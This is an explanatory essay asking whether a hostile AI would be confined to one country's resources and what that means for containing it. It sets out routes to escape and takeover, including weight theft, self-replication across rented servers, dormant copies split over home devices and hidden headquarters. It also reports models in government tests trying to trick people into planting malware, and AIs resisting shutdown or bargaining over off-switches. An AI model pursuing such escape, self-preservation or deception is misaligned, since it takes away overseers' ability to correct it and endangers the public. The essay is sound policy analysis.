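# Would a hostile AI be limited to the resources of one nation-state, and what would that mean for containing it?

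## What the claim says and the terms it uses

The one-state limit is the assumption that a hostile AI, one that has turned against people, would have no more than one country's computers, infrastructure, money and other resources. The idea comes easily because AI systems run on computers, and nearly every computer is inside some country's borders. It suggests that the other countries could cut the AI off or overpower it. Whether the assumption is true matters to governments because a government may be able to end the emergency alone if the whole system is in its country. If the system is spread across six countries, all six governments have to agree, or one of them has to act on the others' territory without asking.

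### Terms

A hostile AI is an AI system that works against human interests, either because of its own goals or because a hostile person or state directs it. The term is broader than the more familiar "rogue AI", which *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses for a system that pursues goals against our interests. It is also broader than "loss of control", a common term in policy writing. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". An AI that an army uses against its enemy is hostile, but nobody has lost control of it. This difference matters a lot for containment because a government that directs such a system will defend the machines it runs on.

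Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems, and today it consists mostly of specialised chips in large data centres. Training is the process that produces a model, and its result is a file of learned numbers called the model's weights. Inference is running the finished model, and running one copy takes far fewer chips than training does. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, expects that the machines used to train one very powerful model could afterwards run millions of copies of it.

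A model's weights are a file, so they can be copied and moved. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model, and deleting one copy leaves the others intact. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Cloud access means renting computers in someone else's data centre over the internet, often across a border. A customer in one country can therefore run a model on chips in another without shipping anything. An AI agent is a model connected to tools so that it can take many actions with little human help. It could in principle rent computers in the same way if it had money and an account.

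Escape means an AI is running on computers its developer does not control. An AI that breaks into a company's network while still running on its developer's machines has done damage but has not escaped, and the developer can still switch it off.

Containment means keeping a hostile AI from gaining resources or doing harm, by confining it, cutting it off or shutting it down. It doesn't require destroying the system. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes containment, which stops an incident in progress by striking at the infrastructure the AI depends on, from "threat neutralization", a later step that removes the AI for good. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, factories and the power supply. An AI would need all five to function at global scale, according to Gruetzemacher, but could keep running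 in one region with only some of them. A contained AI may also lie dormant. Gruetzemacher imagines one that splits its weights across many people's home devices and leaves behind a small program, which reassembles the model once news reports indicate that the emergency measures are ending.

### Four claims inside the assumption

The idea of a hostile AI "in one country" may mean any of four claims, and each can be false while the others are true.

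Location is the claim that all the AI's chips are in one country. Suppose a company runs a model partly at home and partly in a locked data center it owns just over the border. Together the sites hold a small share of the home country's chips, only the company has the keys to the weights, and the foreign site's only data line runs to the home country. Location is false here, and although nothing else has changed, the home government can no longer send inspectors to every machine.

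Quantity means that the AI has at most one country's worth of resources, wherever its machines are. An AI could run and act only within a small country that foreign investors have filled with data centres and keep supplied with chips, fuel and money from several economies. It would then have far more resources than the country could provide by itself, so comparing it with that country's own economy would badly understate its strength.

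Access is the claim that nobody elsewhere holds the weights. It fails once a foreign spy copies the file, even if no chip abroad is running the model, because the copy would remain after the original was shut down. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, raises the possibility that a state behind in the race could steal the weights of the leader's most advanced systems. Theft is unnecessary where developers publish their weights. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a paper from the Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, concede that their country cannot control what foreign nations release and that open models are not far behind those of industry.

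Reach is the claim that the AI can act only inside the country where it runs. The claim fails if the AI has an internet connection, because a single copy at a single site can then attack a hospital on another continent. In August 2026 Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reported something close to this in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. Two models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, took potentially harmful action against real people and organisations outside the test. Among other things, they tried to trick people into putting malware into a public software project. Such a project has users in many countries, so the effects of a successful attempt would have crossed borders.

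The four claims matter at different points of an emergency. If the location claim holds, one government has legal power over every machine, and if the access claim also holds, a shutdown is final. The quantity claim matters if the AI or its protectors resist and other countries have to outmatch them. Whether the reach claim holds affects how much damage those countries suffer in the meantime, and this claim is the most doubtful of the four for any AI with an internet connection.

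### The argument from the limit to containment

The limit would be of little interest if people drew nothing from it. The comforting conclusion runs like this:

1. A hostile AI has only one state's resources, and all of them lie inside that state.
2. The rest of the world is stronger.
3. The rest of the world can detect the AI, agree on a response and act in time.
4. So the rest of the world can contain the AI.

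This argument has no standard text, and no author or school seems to have defended all of it. Parts of it appear in works that reach other conclusions. Amodei comes closest to openly describing an AI as a single, possibly hostile, nation. He asks the reader to imagine being the national security adviser of a major state when a new country appears, with 50 million inhabitants who are all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and think ten times as fast as people elsewhere. But he rejects premise 2, concluding that such a country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world". He also considers the strongest objection, that these geniuses would have no bodies, and answers that they could take over existing robots and that people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met.

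Other works compare AI with a state more loosely. Generous and colleagues write that a rogue AI could pose "state-level threats" to the United States, which describes the size of the danger but not where the machines are. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) likens an unleashed AI to a rogue state because it might steal funds and blackmail opponents. The same passage has the AI copying itself into scattered data centres, so the comparison fits its conduct but clearly not its location. Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined*, as summarised in *Trajectories to 2036*, is more physical, with large numbers of human-level AIs concentrating their resources in sites safe from human interference. This assumes that the resources have fixed locations, but the summary does not place the sites in one country, and the argument for containment needs sites that humans can interfere with.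 These works at most imply a one-state limit, through the comparison with a country.

Premise 2 does not follow from premise 1. Let *s* be the AI's share of the world's resources, and suppose it uses each unit *m* times as effectively as everyone else does. It then equals the rest of the world when *m* × *s* = 1 − *s*, which gives *m* = (1 − *s*)/*s*. With a tenth of the world's resources, the AI would have to be nine times as effective. With a third, it would have to be twice as effective, and with half it would need no advantage. This calculation is crude because it treats skill and resources as freely exchangeable and generously assumes that all the other countries pool everything they have. But it shows that "one country" is too vague to support the premise, since countries differ enormously in what they own.

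The numbers would also change over time. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, gives the main reason to expect one group to pull far ahead. Once a group automates AI research, each generation of systems speeds up work on the next, and a small early lead could grow into a dominance that no rival can match. Wildeford, who argues against a proposal that states deter one another by sabotaging AI projects, doubts that such gaps will open. Wildeford writes that between 2022 and 2025, capabilities rose at a manageable pace and China stayed only about six months behind the United States. That record is weaker evidence about a time when AI systems do most of the research, which is the condition the IAPS argument depends on. Both sources are also mainly about rival states, and a hostile AI that hid its progress would give others less chance to keep up.

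Premise 3 makes several demands, and it fails if any one of them is not met. Detection may come late. Gruetzemacher warns that some kinds of loss of control could unfold faster than people make decisions. Even if an attack is obvious, people may not identify who is responsible, since Generous and colleagues expect AI to enable weapons whose origin is very hard to trace, and disinformation that hides who used them. Governments must then agree, though they may distrust one another more than they fear the AI.

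### Why the limit does not decide the matter

Even if premise 1 is entirely true, containment can fail because the host government may refuse to act. It might depend on the system for its economy or defence, or it might take foreign warnings for a trick to slow it down. Other states would then have to choose between pressuring the host and using force against it, and the host may have powerful allies or nuclear weapons. Threatening the AI itself could be useless. Generous and colleagues point out that deterrence needs an opponent who weighs consequences and fears punishment, and they doubt that an uncontrolled AI would share those incentives.

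An AI may also do harm before the government notices it. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) describes a hypothetical scenario in which an AI designs and releases a new biological weapon and passes it off as a terrorist attack or a natural outbreak. The spreading disease then weakens the government's ability to notice the AI or respond to it. The broader point does not depend on the details of the scenario. An AI running only on chips in one building could cause a pandemic in every country, and switching it off afterwards would not stop the disease.

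So the limit is not sufficient for containment. It is not necessary either, because people may be able to stop an AI that has spread to many countries if it is weak enough or if they cooperate well enough. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a short fictional scenario in which a leading AI system breaks out of its security measures, copies itself to many rentable servers and carries out a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that kills hundreds of people. Governments recognise the problem, then shut down and delete every copy. The scenario is coherent, but it is meant to motivate a discussion of treaties and is not evidence that events would go that way.

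Gruetzemacher sorts hostile AI systems by how capable they are and how deeply they have embedded themselves in infrastructure, and both affect how easily a dispersed system could be stopped. A system that scores low on both is a "nuisance rogue", which may resist shutdown and do real harm but lacks the means to pose a serious containment problem. A swarm of modestly capable agents spread over cloud servers and household devices is much harder to get rid of, because the agents copy themselves and adapt. But containment aims to stop an AI from gaining resources and doing harm, and a government can achieve that even if stray copies survive, much as a country can suppress an outbreak without eradicating the disease.

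### Three cases

What containment would demand depends on how the AI stands to the world's governments, and three cases differ enough to need separate treatment.

In the simplest case, the AI runs on machines inside one state, and that state wants to stop it. Its government has legal authority over the machines and can send people to them. Timing still matters, because Gruetzemacher describes only a brief period after a highly capable system escapes human control when it still depends on computers that investigators can identify, having not yet built up spares elsewhere.

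If an AI is spread over several states, no government is in that position. Gruetzemacher notes that an incident may begin in one country, but that dealing with a system that has embedded itself worldwide will require either coordination or violations of other nations' sovereignty. The spread from one country to many could be abrupt. Gruetzemacher thinks an emergency is unlikely to call for closing just two or three data centres, because an AI that the operators of one facility can't handle has probably spread well beyond it or consists of many agents working together. If that is right, there may be no long stage in which the AI has spread throughout one country but not beyond it.

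The remaining case is an AI that a state shelters or arms. Even if all its chips are in one country, it may be harder to contain than a dispersed system because an army defends the data centre. The state may have built the AI to use against others. Amodei lists the risk that a dictator or another powerful actor controls the new "country" and uses it to dominate the rest. The AI may also find a protector later. *AI Emergency Preparedness* counts AI systems that partner with hostile states among the plausible dangers. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* describes how an AI could make its allies stronger in return for protection and resources. It adds that the AI could hide backdoors in the technology it develops for them. A government that took in the AI as a weapon might then be unable to switch it off.

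## Theoretical arguments for and against a one-state limit

The theoretical case for a one-state limit rests on the difficulty of gaining power, since nothing about computers themselves would confine a hostile AI to one country's resources. An AI that starts out in one data centre has no land, factories or followers, and would have to get them from people who have reasons to refuse. Other governments would resist it with their own AI systems, and if AI becomes more capable only gradually, they would have years to learn how to do this.

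### The case for a limit

Much of this case comes from Katja Grace (2022), who still considers AI a reasonable thing to worry about. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* lists gaps in the argument that AI poses an existential risk, or x-risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or something comparably bad. One gap is that human power comes largely from what people have built up together. Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, a person of average intelligence in present-day America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks, furniture and electronics from across the oceans. Bob can do this because of other people's knowledge, tools and institutions, and hardly at all because of his own intelligence. By this reasoning, an AI as clever as one person would be about as weak as Alice if it had to manage alone, and a somewhat cleverer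 one would not be much stronger. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even though John von Neumann, a mathematician of legendary ability, worked on it.

If Grace is right, an AI's resources depend heavily on what the people around it allow. It may be unable to own property, vote or hold a position of power, and the money it earns may go to the company that owns it. People may refuse to trust it with important work because they can't tell what it wants. An AI that sought a second country's resources would have to overcome these obstacles again there.

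Grace also doubts that intelligence always outweighs money, allies and social standing. She cites a rough estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is a modest reward for a large difference in test scores. But we can learn little about AI from this evidence, because a clever person can't make a million copies of herself. Grace recognises that quantity matters and writes that AI systems that are together slightly more capable than von Neumann probably could not take over the world, but that systems as capable as a million present-day civilisations probably could. She also guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating.

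People who use AI as a tool also get stronger as AI improves, so Grace thinks a hostile AI should be compared with people who have the best tools of the day. In her example, incredible virtual prosecutors would face incredible virtual defence attorneys, leaving things as they were. The same may be true of hacking and computer security. It is less true of biological weapons, because an attacker needs to succeed only once while defenders have to protect everybody.

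Timothy Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, holds a similar view because a great deal of knowledge is in the heads and private databases of millions of people and organisations, and he thinks a single system would struggle to collect it. He therefore expects "a pluralistic and competitive economy" not very different from today's, in which a hostile AI would be one competitor among many, rather than a "singleton", meaning one agent that dominates the world.

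In the discussion of Lee's article, one participant argues that a million AIs thinking at 100 times human speed could design a rocket much sooner than people could, but somebody would still have to build and test it, and AI could speed up those steps only a little. Another participant answers that engineers get new skyscrapers right at the first attempt by using past data and simulations. On this view, an AI could still need some physical tests, as long as it needed few enough to stay ahead of people. The disagreement matters for a one-state limit because factories and test sites, which a cyberattack does not need, take up space in some country, where inspectors may find them.

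The argument from time is harder to judge. Grace describes a possible future in which AI does a minuscule share of the world's thinking at first and most of it only after several decades. By then people have long experience of dealing with its attempts to gain power. She presents this as a possibility the usual argument has not ruled out, and the IAPS think tank's point about automated AI research is a reason to expect faster growth. A slow rise would also weaken the one-state limit in one respect, because over several decades companies would put AI to work in nearly every country. A system that turned hostile late would already be running far from where it began.

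José Luis Ricón argues in *Set Sail For Fail?* (Nintil, 2022) that how far an AI could get depends on its surroundings as well as its abilities. A small data centre in the Amazon jungle could do nothing of interest, he writes, and one in 17th-century London could do little, however capable the AI running on it was. The danger arises in a connected society, where customers can rent computers almost anonymously and people so often deal with one another through screens that an AI can pass for a person. Ricón infers that governments and companies could improve humanity's odds in a conflict with AI through better computer security, stronger defences against disease and coordination among the owners of large computing centres. If he is right, people would have to build a one-state limit themselves, into the same networks that their economies depend on.

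### Hundreds of millions of copies

Grace's doubts apply mainly to one AI or a few. Holden Karnofsky considers a very large number in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), on his blog Cold Takes. He asks only whether AIs could win if they attacked people together, not why they would. He assumes that each AI is no cleverer than a person and can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do.

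Training a model takes much more computation than running one copy, so the computation used for training could instead run many copies. Karnofsky assumes that a company trains the first such AI around 2036. By Ricón's account of the estimate, training takes about 10^30 operations, and each copy then needs about 10^14 operations per second, or 3.15 × 10^21 per year. Dividing the training total by the yearly figure gives about 320 million copies running for a year, in line with the "several hundred million" that Karnofsky reports. This would be more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money to pay for more machines, which might raise their number to billions.

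If the estimate is even roughly right, one company's computers could run as many copies of an AI as a large country has workers. The AI could therefore have a very large workforce even if all the machines were inside one state. The world's workers would heavily outnumber the copies at first, but people sleep and seldom all work towards one goal.

Ricón disputes the estimate of hundreds of millions of copies. A model runs quickly only if its weights are in the chips' memory, and he argues that memory limits the number of copies long before processing speed does. His example is GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI language model that by his figures took 1,024 chips to train. At 32 gigabytes each, those chips have 32,768 gigabytes of memory. The model takes up 350 gigabytes, so the chips can hold only about 90 copies, although their speed alone would suggest roughly 100,000. Ricón allows for a hundredfold improvement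 in efficiency, which would still give only thousands of copies.

One weakness of this objection is that a single set of weights in memory can serve many users at once, which is how companies run public chatbots. Each conversation takes some extra memory, so memory still limits how many agents can work at once, but that limit is much higher than the number of complete copies that fit on the chips. Ricón does not think the danger depends on the number of agents. He imagines a company like Google whose employees share their thoughts instantly, remember as much as they like and think 100 times as fast as normal people. He thinks an AI equal to that company would be an existential threat given enough time, whether one counts it as one system or many.

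People could still switch off the servers. Karnofsky agrees that this would hinder hostile AIs, because most servers are concentrated in a few areas that governments could shut down or attack. The AIs would need at least one site that people could not shut down, which he calls a headquarters. A fairly small property might be enough, and there could be several, some hidden inside the computer systems of companies that noticed nothing wrong. He doubts that warning signs would be enough for people to stop the AIs in time. He notes that civil wars and revolutions have warning signs too, yet people can go from peace to fighting quickly once they see a chance to succeed together.

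In the scenario that Karnofsky considers most likely, companies have placed AIs throughout the world economy before any conflict starts. A hostile AI headquarters in one country could then get help from AIs in other countries, including some that governments were relying on to fight it. Measuring the threat by the size of the headquarters or its host country would therefore underestimate it.

### Whether rival AIs would check one another

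The prospect of many AIs reassures some people. In *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, Ramez Naam contrasts a future with one extremely powerful AI with a "plural" future in which almost everyone has access to powerful AI. In the plural future, safety comes from checks and balances, because every system has rivals. A hostile AI in one country would face the AIs of all the others, much as an aggressive state faces an alliance.

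Karnofsky calls the balance of power a reasonable objection to many frightening stories about AI. He thinks it fails if AIs in general have goals that differ from people's and are willing to coordinate. Two countries might have equally strong AIs, but this balance would not help either country if the AIs sided together against people. Karnofsky would therefore compare the total number and resources of AIs with those of humans.

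The advantage a hostile AI needs depends on whether other AI systems stay loyal to the countries that use them. Suppose again that the hostile AI has a tenth of the world's resources, and so needs a ninefold advantage, and that other AI systems control three-tenths of what the remaining countries own. If those systems stop working, the countries are left with 63 percent of the world's resources, and the hostile AI has to be 6.3 times as effective as they are. If the systems change sides, the hostile AI has 37 percent of the world's resources and needs an advantage of only 1.7. Countries that rely on AI for their defence gain strength from it, but they also lose more if it stops working or changes sides.

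AIs that obey their governments will oppose each other when their governments do. AIs with goals of their own might also fight if those goals conflict, but they might share an interest in removing human restrictions. Two AIs could cooperate until people could no longer restrict them, then settle their differences. To cooperate, they would have to make contact without alerting anyone and trust each other's promises, although each would know that the other was willing to deceive its owners.

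In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein illustrates the difficulty of coordinating with an example from Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied conflict. A mob of twenty could easily overpower one man with six bullets, but it will fail if its members can't coordinate. Goldstein suggests that people could make coordination harder for AIs by building them with a wide range of designs, so that they think in very different ways. He also suggests tying each AI closely to one human state, perhaps by giving it some political and legal rights there, so that it identifies with that state rather than with other AIs.

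Copies of one model could coordinate much more easily than different models could. Rival states could well end up with the same model, since one may steal it from the other or both may download it. The copies have had the same training, so they probably have the same dispositions. Each can also predict what the others will do by working out what it would do in their place, so they may need little or no communication. If the model has a hidden goal, such as giving AIs control of as many computers as possible, every copy has it. If a government used one copy to guard against another, the guarding copy would therefore have reason to help the other.

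Copies of a model with identical weights do not necessarily share a purpose. If each copy's main goal is to keep itself running, the copies may compete for chips. If each copy faithfully does what its current user asks, copies in two armies will fight for their own sides. Models from different companies may also have similar faults, because developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods. The balance of power works best when the AIs on each side differ in training as well as ownership, and when their owners have good evidence that the AIs are loyal.

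### Bargaining instead of fighting

Even an AI whose goals conflict with ours may prefer a deal to a war. Goldstein examines this possibility using the political scientist James Fearon's bargaining model of war. He applies the model only to AIs whose power is broadly comparable to humanity's, because a vastly stronger AI would have no need to bargain with people.

Suppose two sides, A and B, both want a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability *p*, the winner takes everything that is left, and the war destroys a share *d* of the pot. The argument then runs as follows:

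1. A can expect *p*(1 − *d*) from a war, and B can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*).
2. These amounts add up to 1 − *d*, which is less than the whole pot.
3. A prefers peace if its peaceful share *x* is more than *p*(1 − *d*). B prefers peace if the remainder, 1 − *x*, is more than (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*).
4. Both sides therefore prefer any *x* between *p*(1 − *d*) and 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to fighting. The width of this range is *d*, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

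Goldstein's paper gives the upper end of the range as (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), but this appears to be a slip, because that expression is B's expected gain from war.

Suppose an AI and a group of governments dispute control of 100 data centres. Each side has an even chance of winning a war, which would destroy 20 of the data centres. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 80 = 40 data centres to each side. If the AI takes 45 and the governments keep 55, both do better than they would expect to in a war. If the AI's chance of winning were only 30 percent, the governments could offer it less, and any offer between 24 and 44 would leave both sides better off than fighting.

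The model predicts peace only if the two sides roughly agree on who would win and can trust each other to keep the bargain. Goldstein expects both conditions to be hard to meet. Suppose the AI puts its chance of victory at 80 percent, while the governments put it at 30 percent. The AI will then demand at least 64 of the 100 data centres and the governments at least 56, so no division can satisfy both. With these costs of war, a deal is possible only if the AI's estimate of its chances is no more than 25 percentage points above the governments' estimate.

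Gaps of that size are plausible because scores on AI tests don't translate into chances of winning a war, and nobody has experience of such a war. Goldstein adds that some leaders may regard AIs as docile tools and be certain of victory. A mistaken belief in the one-state limit could do similar damage. If governments thought an AI had only the machines in one country when it also had hidden machines abroad, they would underestimate it and offer it too little.

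Trust is difficult because the AI's power is likely to grow, so it may be able to demand a better deal later. Suppose the governments and the AI are in a dispute over 100 data centres and will later have one over 1,000. The AI's chance of winning a war is 50 percent now and will be 90 percent by the second dispute. A war now would decide who gets all 1,100, and a war at either time would destroy a fifth of the data centres at stake. By fighting now, the governments can expect 0.5 × 0.8 × 1,100 = 440 data centres. If they wait, they can keep at most 100 now and 280 later, because the AI could expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 720 from a later war and would not settle for less. That total of 380 is less than 440, so the governments do better by attacking now. The AI could promise them a larger share of the 1,000, but nobody could make it keep the promise.

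Political scientists call such an attack a preventive war. Goldstein's examples include Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons. If a hostile AI were still confined to one state but expected to become stronger once it got out, other countries would have the same kind of reason to strike while it was confined. The AI could foresee this, so it would have a reason to strike first or to hide.

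An AI that compromises by accepting an off-switch faces the same problem, because agreeing makes it weaker and it can't be sure that people will keep the rest of the deal once they can turn it off. Giving the AI even limited permission to improve itself would instead make it somewhat stronger in the next round of talks.

### War with an enemy that has no territory

When bargaining fails, the two sides may still fight a limited war. They may spare each other's cities, avoid certain weapons or keep the fighting inside one region, as China and the United States did in Korea. Goldstein treats this as a coordination problem. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if both fight without restraint. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Holding back is the better choice only if a side thinks its enemy is at least 50% likely to do the same.

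Schelling argued that enemies form such expectations around focal points, which are conspicuous lines where each side expects the other to stop. A coast, a national border, or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons can serve as one. A line works better if it protects something on both sides. For example, an army that spares enemy civilians has reason to hope that the enemy will do the same.

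An AI may have no civilians, cities or territory that people could offer to spare in return for their own safety. Its data centres may be in human cities, where attacking them would kill many of the people the attack was meant to protect. Human armies usually get weaker the farther they are from home, which helps keep the peace between states on distant continents, but Goldstein sees no obvious equivalent for AI.

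A national border might not contain a hostile AI even if all its machines were in one country. Other countries could offer to leave the host country alone if the AI stayed inside it, but the AI might not care whether the host country survived. If the AI had machines in several countries, it would also be unclear which border the offer referred to.

Goldstein may exaggerate the asymmetry. An AI needs chips and electricity, and both depend on equipment that has a fixed location and is expensive to replace. The AI would presumably want to keep that equipment, so people could threaten to destroy it. Goldstein himself mentions a way to do this, adapted from a 1955 proposal by the physicist Leo Szilard. People would publish a list matching each human city with a computing cluster, so that the AI knew in advance what it would lose by attacking.

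He also suggests giving AIs their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that any war could be about its borders. This would deliberately create a one-state limit. The territory would restrain the AIs only if they had more to lose there than to gain elsewhere, and an AI with a secret copy of itself in another country would have less to lose than it seemed.

### AI-run states and states that shelter an AI

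An AI might also take over a state by force. Goldstein points out that most wars today are civil wars and that countries with weak political institutions are especially vulnerable to them. AIs that had few rights in such a country might rebel. They could start without a government, since guerrillas can do serious damage with only loose coordination. If they won, they would control a state, and their later conflicts with people could be wars between states.

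Although the victorious AIs would have borders and a capital, they would probably not be limited to one state's resources. Weak states tend to have few advanced chips, so the AIs would probably keep using computers elsewhere. Ruling a state would also give them a government's protection under international law, and other countries would not want to bomb its human population. Goldstein proposes that governments commit in advance to intervene against an AI revolution in a weak state. He also considers changing international norms so that strong states could intervene in weak ones more freely, but ambitious governments could use the same norms as an excuse for conquest. The whole scenario is speculative, and he does not estimate how likely it is.

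An AI would not need a revolution if a government were willing to shelter it. Karnofsky thinks AIs could make a deal with a government to defend their headquarters. Over time the AIs might acquire enough weapons and human allies there that other countries would hesitate to attack the site, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. Other governments might see that the AIs were gathering resources and behaving badly but be unable to tell how dangerous they were. Ricón wonders whether a takeover would be more likely to start in a country with corrupt officials, since AIs that build factories would eventually need some way to defend them.

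The bargaining model helps to explain why such an alliance could be hard to break up. The host would have to give up the AI, its main source of strength, before it could be sure of the reward. If other countries feared the AI enough, they could offer the host more than the AI was worth to it, but a host that distrusted them might still refuse.

The host and the AI would also have trouble trusting each other. The host would want to be able to switch the AI off, and the AI would want to prevent this. As the AI grew stronger, the host would have a reason to turn against it while it still could, and the AI would know that. Other countries could make the host more likely to turn against the AI by promising not to punish it for sheltering the AI and by helping it with the shutdown. Threats against the whole country might instead convince its government that only the AI could protect it.

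### Replication without a state

An AI may also manage without any government's help. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, described this possibility in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). First, a model gets out of its developer's control, for example because someone steals its weights. Its copies then obtain money and computing power, which they use to run more copies while avoiding being shut down. Once the population is large, it does serious harm. METR estimated that such a population might take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year and do as much work as thousands or even millions of people. It found no decisive barrier to replication on this scale.

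If an advanced AI chip costs two dollars an hour to rent, an income of 200 million dollars would pay for about 11,400 chips for a year, far fewer than a leading AI company has. The AI population would therefore have much less computing power than one large country, so the quantity claim would be true of it. The location claim could still be false, because the chips might be in dozens of countries.

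METR nevertheless gave this threat lower priority than others, and there are good reasons to do so. Developers may be able to prevent the initial loss of control, and an AI capable enough to build up such a population might do more damage from inside its developer's data centres, where it would have more chips and would not need to pay for them.

People disagree about whether companies that sell computing power could stop a hostile AI's growth by refusing to supply it. Ricón is fairly optimistic that they could. He expects that advanced models will need too much memory for personal computers and that spreading one model over many such machines would make it very slow. Useful copies would then have to run in large data centres. Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba and a handful of other companies own most of the relevant ones, so good security at these companies would do much to limit the AI's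 growth.

Several people who read Ricón's essay before publication were less confident. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about AI risk, replied that spreading the work over many machines is more practical than Ricón thinks, and that someone could seize a lot of computing power inside data centres without the owners noticing. Another reader, Niccolò Zanichelli, pointed to a simulation of training large models over the internet. Training took 1.3 to 3.5 times as long as usual, and the slowest arrangement linked eight cities on three continents. Ricón answered that the simulated machines were specialised AI chips, whose owners are probably more careful about security than the average home computer owner. He concedes that he could be wrong if developers learn to compress capable models enough to run on ordinary, poorly protected servers.

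The outcome also depends on what the AI copies. Some agents copy only their instructions and stored memories and keep using a company's model over the internet. That company can stop them all by closing their accounts. An agent that has the model's weights can move to another supplier of computing power when one cuts it off.

A refusal to sell would cut off an agent of that kind only if nearly every supplier took part. If companies in thirty countries check who their customers are and companies in one country do not, the AI can rent its computers in that country. Incomplete checks would still slow its growth by leaving it with fewer and more expensive machines. Governments would then have more time to find the copies while there were still few of them.

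## Where the world's AI computing power is and who can rent it

Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips that China makes itself, according to *Geopolitics of AI* by the research organisation Epoch AI. These figures suggest that a hostile AI that needed a great many chips would probably have to find them in one country, as the one-state limit assumes. But people in other countries can rent many of those chips, and an AI needs very few of them to run a copy of itself.

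### How researchers count the chips

Epoch AI's shares come from an online tool, released in October 2026, that combines customs records with estimates of domestic production. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the tool, explains that the method works because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, joining each finished chip to its memory and casing. Most chips then leave the island, so they pass through customs at least once. In the first half of 2026 the United States took 78 percent of new AI compute, so its lead was still growing. China had about 18 percent of the chips by number but only 10 percent of the computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips.

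Other researchers count machines instead of shipments. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) used a list of individual large systems and found that the United States had around 75 percent of their total performance in March 2025 and China around 15 percent. Epoch AI's list, which gives each system's location, owner, chip type and a certainty rating, showed nearly the same shares two months later. Germany, Japan and France, which used to lead in scientific supercomputing, had only marginal shares.

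Public lists of AI supercomputers omit undisclosed systems. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, China's share doubled from about 20 percent at the start of 2019 to about 40 percent at the start of 2022, then fell, but the researchers can't tell whether the rise was real or came from gaps in their data. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026), who use Epoch AI's list, treat its Chinese figures as lower bounds because it includes only verified systems and China reveals little about its computing infrastructure.

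In January 2026, the world's stock of AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The best source for this total is chip sales, which Epoch AI estimates from company accounts, other disclosures and the work of market analysts. It converts different chips into H100-equivalents based on their computing power. For example, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the chips it makes for Google in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* counts them as 2 million H100-equivalents, or 2.5 each.

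That total covers five chip designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), which Epoch AI believes account for the large majority of the world's capacity. It leaves out smaller designers and most chips sold before 2022, but includes chips that customers have received and not yet installed.

Secrecy makes all three methods less reliable. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute notes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that states may have large numbers of chips in military data centres and refuse to let anyone count them, and that a state expecting a future ban might stockpile chips in advance. Sales figures would include a chip that an army bought from Nvidia but would not show which base it went to.

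Undisclosed computing power in China is unlikely to erase the American lead, because China would have to be hiding more than six times as much as Epoch AI estimates it has. But a hostile AI doesn't need to match the United States. A 1 percent error in the world total is 150,000 H100-equivalents, and no published dataset is accurate enough to rule out a hidden stock of that size.

Barnett writes that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power. Large sites are much easier to find than small ones, and they differ greatly in size. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

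### Location, ownership, law and use

A chip's location doesn't show who controls it. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) separates activities on a country's territory from those of companies headquartered there. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of the activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam has the opposite pattern, with four activities on its territory and one belonging to a Vietnamese company. The report stresses that neither hosting an activity nor being home to the company is enough to give a government control.

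American companies own an even larger share of the world's AI chips than the chips' location suggests. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. But most developers of the leading AI models train and run them on someone else's chips, according to the documentation for Epoch AI's ownership data. In an emergency, a developer may therefore be unable to switch off the machines running its model, and the machines' owner may not know what they are running.

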